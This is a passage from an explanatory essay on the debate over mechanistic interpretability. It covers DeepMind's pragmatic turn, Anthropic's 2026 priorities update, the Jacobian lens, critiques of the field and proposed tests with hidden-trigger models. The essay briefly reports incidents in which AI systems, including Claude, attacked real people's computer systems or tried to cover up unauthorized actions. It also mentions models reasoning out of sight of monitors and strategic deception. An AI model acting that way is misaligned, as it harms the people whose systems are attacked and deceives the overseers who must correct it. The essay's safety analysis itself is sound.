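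The advice would change which models circuits researchers study. The team doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 small good default choices, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. These include most of the models whose circuits researchers understand best. The advice still allows circuit tracing, since the team thinks attribution graphs should be a standard tool wherever transcoders are already available.

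### Objections to judging research by tasks

In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. He also worried that much of the AI safety community had stopped trying to solve misalignment and settled for small reductions in risk. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from such incremental work, so anyone who thinks it can succeed should generally prefer it.

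Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected science may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they think researchers already favour it too heavily because they enjoy it. Their rule is to look for signs of progress within two weeks and drop a direction that shows none. The *Distill* group spent months on curve detectors alone, so under this rule it would have had to decide deliberately to continue. Nanda and colleagues allow this when researchers still have ideas or see progress.

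*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection, that the tests favor research that improves scores, whether or not it explains anything. It argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. Its example is a type of tool that describes activations in words. Users can't trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model did not have.

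This is a real danger when the task is only to control behaviour. It is less serious when the task is to find a hidden goal or predict an unexpected failure, because an invented explanation should usually fail at those tasks. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn of a similar problem. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score very well and still miss strategic deception.

The dispute also revives a disagreement from 2020, when *Zoom In* drew on Kuhn to argue that usefulness is not enough to judge an explanation by. Another commenter on the DeepMind post supported practical tests by quoting Kuhn's claim that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. Both uses of Kuhn are fair, but they apply to different stages of a field. A young field may need time to find its problems, but after several years it is reasonable to ask which ones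 it has solved.

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly focused on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

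Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the case for relying on the method that worked in the Gemini shutdown study. It makes looking inside models more urgent, but it is also a reason to prefer methods that will be ready soon.

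The other pressure comes from incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its context led to the decision.

Under the update, full decomposition is therefore no longer the team's main purpose, but circuits remain part of its work. The team says it aims to monitor misalignment that a model does not express, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and study cognition and generalisation more broadly. Tracing how one feature led to another can help find the causes of unwanted behaviour, even if most of the model remains unexplained. Anthropic also kept publishing circuit work in 2026, including *HeadVis* and the study of which features a given feature connects to, both in May.

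The Jacobian lens is an example of work at another level. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Like the logit lens, it reads an intermediate layer, but it uses a matrix made for that layer by averaging Jacobians (tables of rates of change) from many token positions.

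Some positions give very noisy values, which can distort the average. If four positions give effects of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 9, the average is 3, although three are close to 1. An improved version from October 2026 sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns how to weight them. In practice it mostly discards the bad clusters, and Anthropic reports that it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

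An investigator can use this kind of lens to see which concepts a model was considering without mapping its circuits. But Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe these concepts as a small privileged set on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the trigger for the security flaw lay in the automatic part, the lens might miss it, and the original argument for completeness would still apply.

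### Whether networks are too complex

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the programme rests on a flawed assumption and has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They consider a large network a complex system, and think we can't expect to reduce its behaviour to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. They prefer to study its higher-level properties. Hendrycks later commented on the DeepMind post that the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

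In a stronger version of the complexity argument, the quickest way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its environment. A detailed description of its parts would then not make prediction faster. Reliable predictions about new situations would require a coarser model that leaves out most of the detail.

The large size of Turner and colleagues' description of a one-layer model fits this criticism, as do the many prompts on which attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". But "failed to provide insight" is too strong, because Lindsey and colleagues could hardly have changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento without some insight into how it finds a state's capital.

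A model's complexity is a stronger argument against seeking a short explanation of it than against seeking a complete one. Nobody can remember the whole source code of an operating system, but engineers can search it for every instruction that sends data over the network. A searchable list of a model's parts could be similarly useful if its entries were accurate, but explanations built from transcoders can misrepresent the model. Searching the entries one by one would also miss any harmful behaviour that arose from thousands of parts that each look harmless.

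OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* suggests changing the networks instead, by extending sparse training to larger systems. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required.

An older complaint is that even correct explanations may not be worth much. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* joked that induction heads put researchers on track to reverse-engineer "the mechanism of regex", a standard tool for matching patterns in text. The post admits this is a feeling and not a real argument. But the complaint does identify a gap in the safety case, because explaining how a model repeats text is far from explaining how it might deceive.

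### Legible neurons and AI agents

Cammarata draws the opposite conclusion from the past few years. If most neurons are understandable, as his audits suggest, researchers can study the network itself and skip the difficult training of a substitute. They could watch data flow through its circuits and use AI agents to run experiments on a scale people could not manage.

Labour has been a serious limit. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. Even at ten neurons a month, faster than the *Distill* group studied its curve detectors, one researcher would need about 307 years to study them all. Many agents working in parallel could finish much sooner, which makes the fallback in Olah's 2023 essay seem practical.

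In a study by Tigges and colleagues, agents did the experiments and wrote the neuron descriptions, which shows that part of the plan works. The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The tests matter as much as the agents, because plausible descriptions are easy to produce and nobody could check thousands of them by hand.

Automation doesn't remove the need to understand the results. At 20 words each, descriptions of GPT-2 small's neurons would run to about 737,000 words, and they would still not explain how the neurons work together. People would probably need other agents to search and summarise the descriptions. If those agents had the same faults as the model under investigation, they might miss what the investigators wanted to find, so the tests could not rely on an agent's judgement.

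### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Experiments can test whether neurons are good units for explaining a whole model. Researchers could extend Tigges and colleagues' simulation test to all the neurons in a layer, then to several layers, and check whether the model still works. If small errors quickly added up, that would support the critics who say that understanding neurons separately is not enough.

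Researchers could also test whether detailed reverse engineering finds dangers that less laborious methods miss. They could train models with hidden triggers too rare for ordinary tests to find, then give several teams the same budget and different methods. If circuits or full decompositions never helped, the safety argument for them would be much weaker. If one did help, that would be good evidence for the method, but not proof that it could find every trigger in a larger model.

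How soon AGI will arrive is also a factual question, but researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone can answer it. Nanda and colleagues base their central claim partly on the possibility that AGI will arrive fairly soon. Someone who expects it to take decades has more reason to spend years on a theory that might fail.

People who agree on all of this could still disagree about what researchers should work on. Suppose two people both give complete reverse engineering a 5 per cent chance of working in time. One may want many researchers on it because no other method could rule out a hidden trigger. The other may prefer to assign them to monitoring and investigating current models, where they are much more likely to prevent some harm. Nanda and colleagues fall between the two. They want some of the field to continue with basic science, but think the next researcher to choose a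 project should usually choose a practical one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full-time on pragmatic interpretability, so even a few dozen researchers changing direction would make a large difference.
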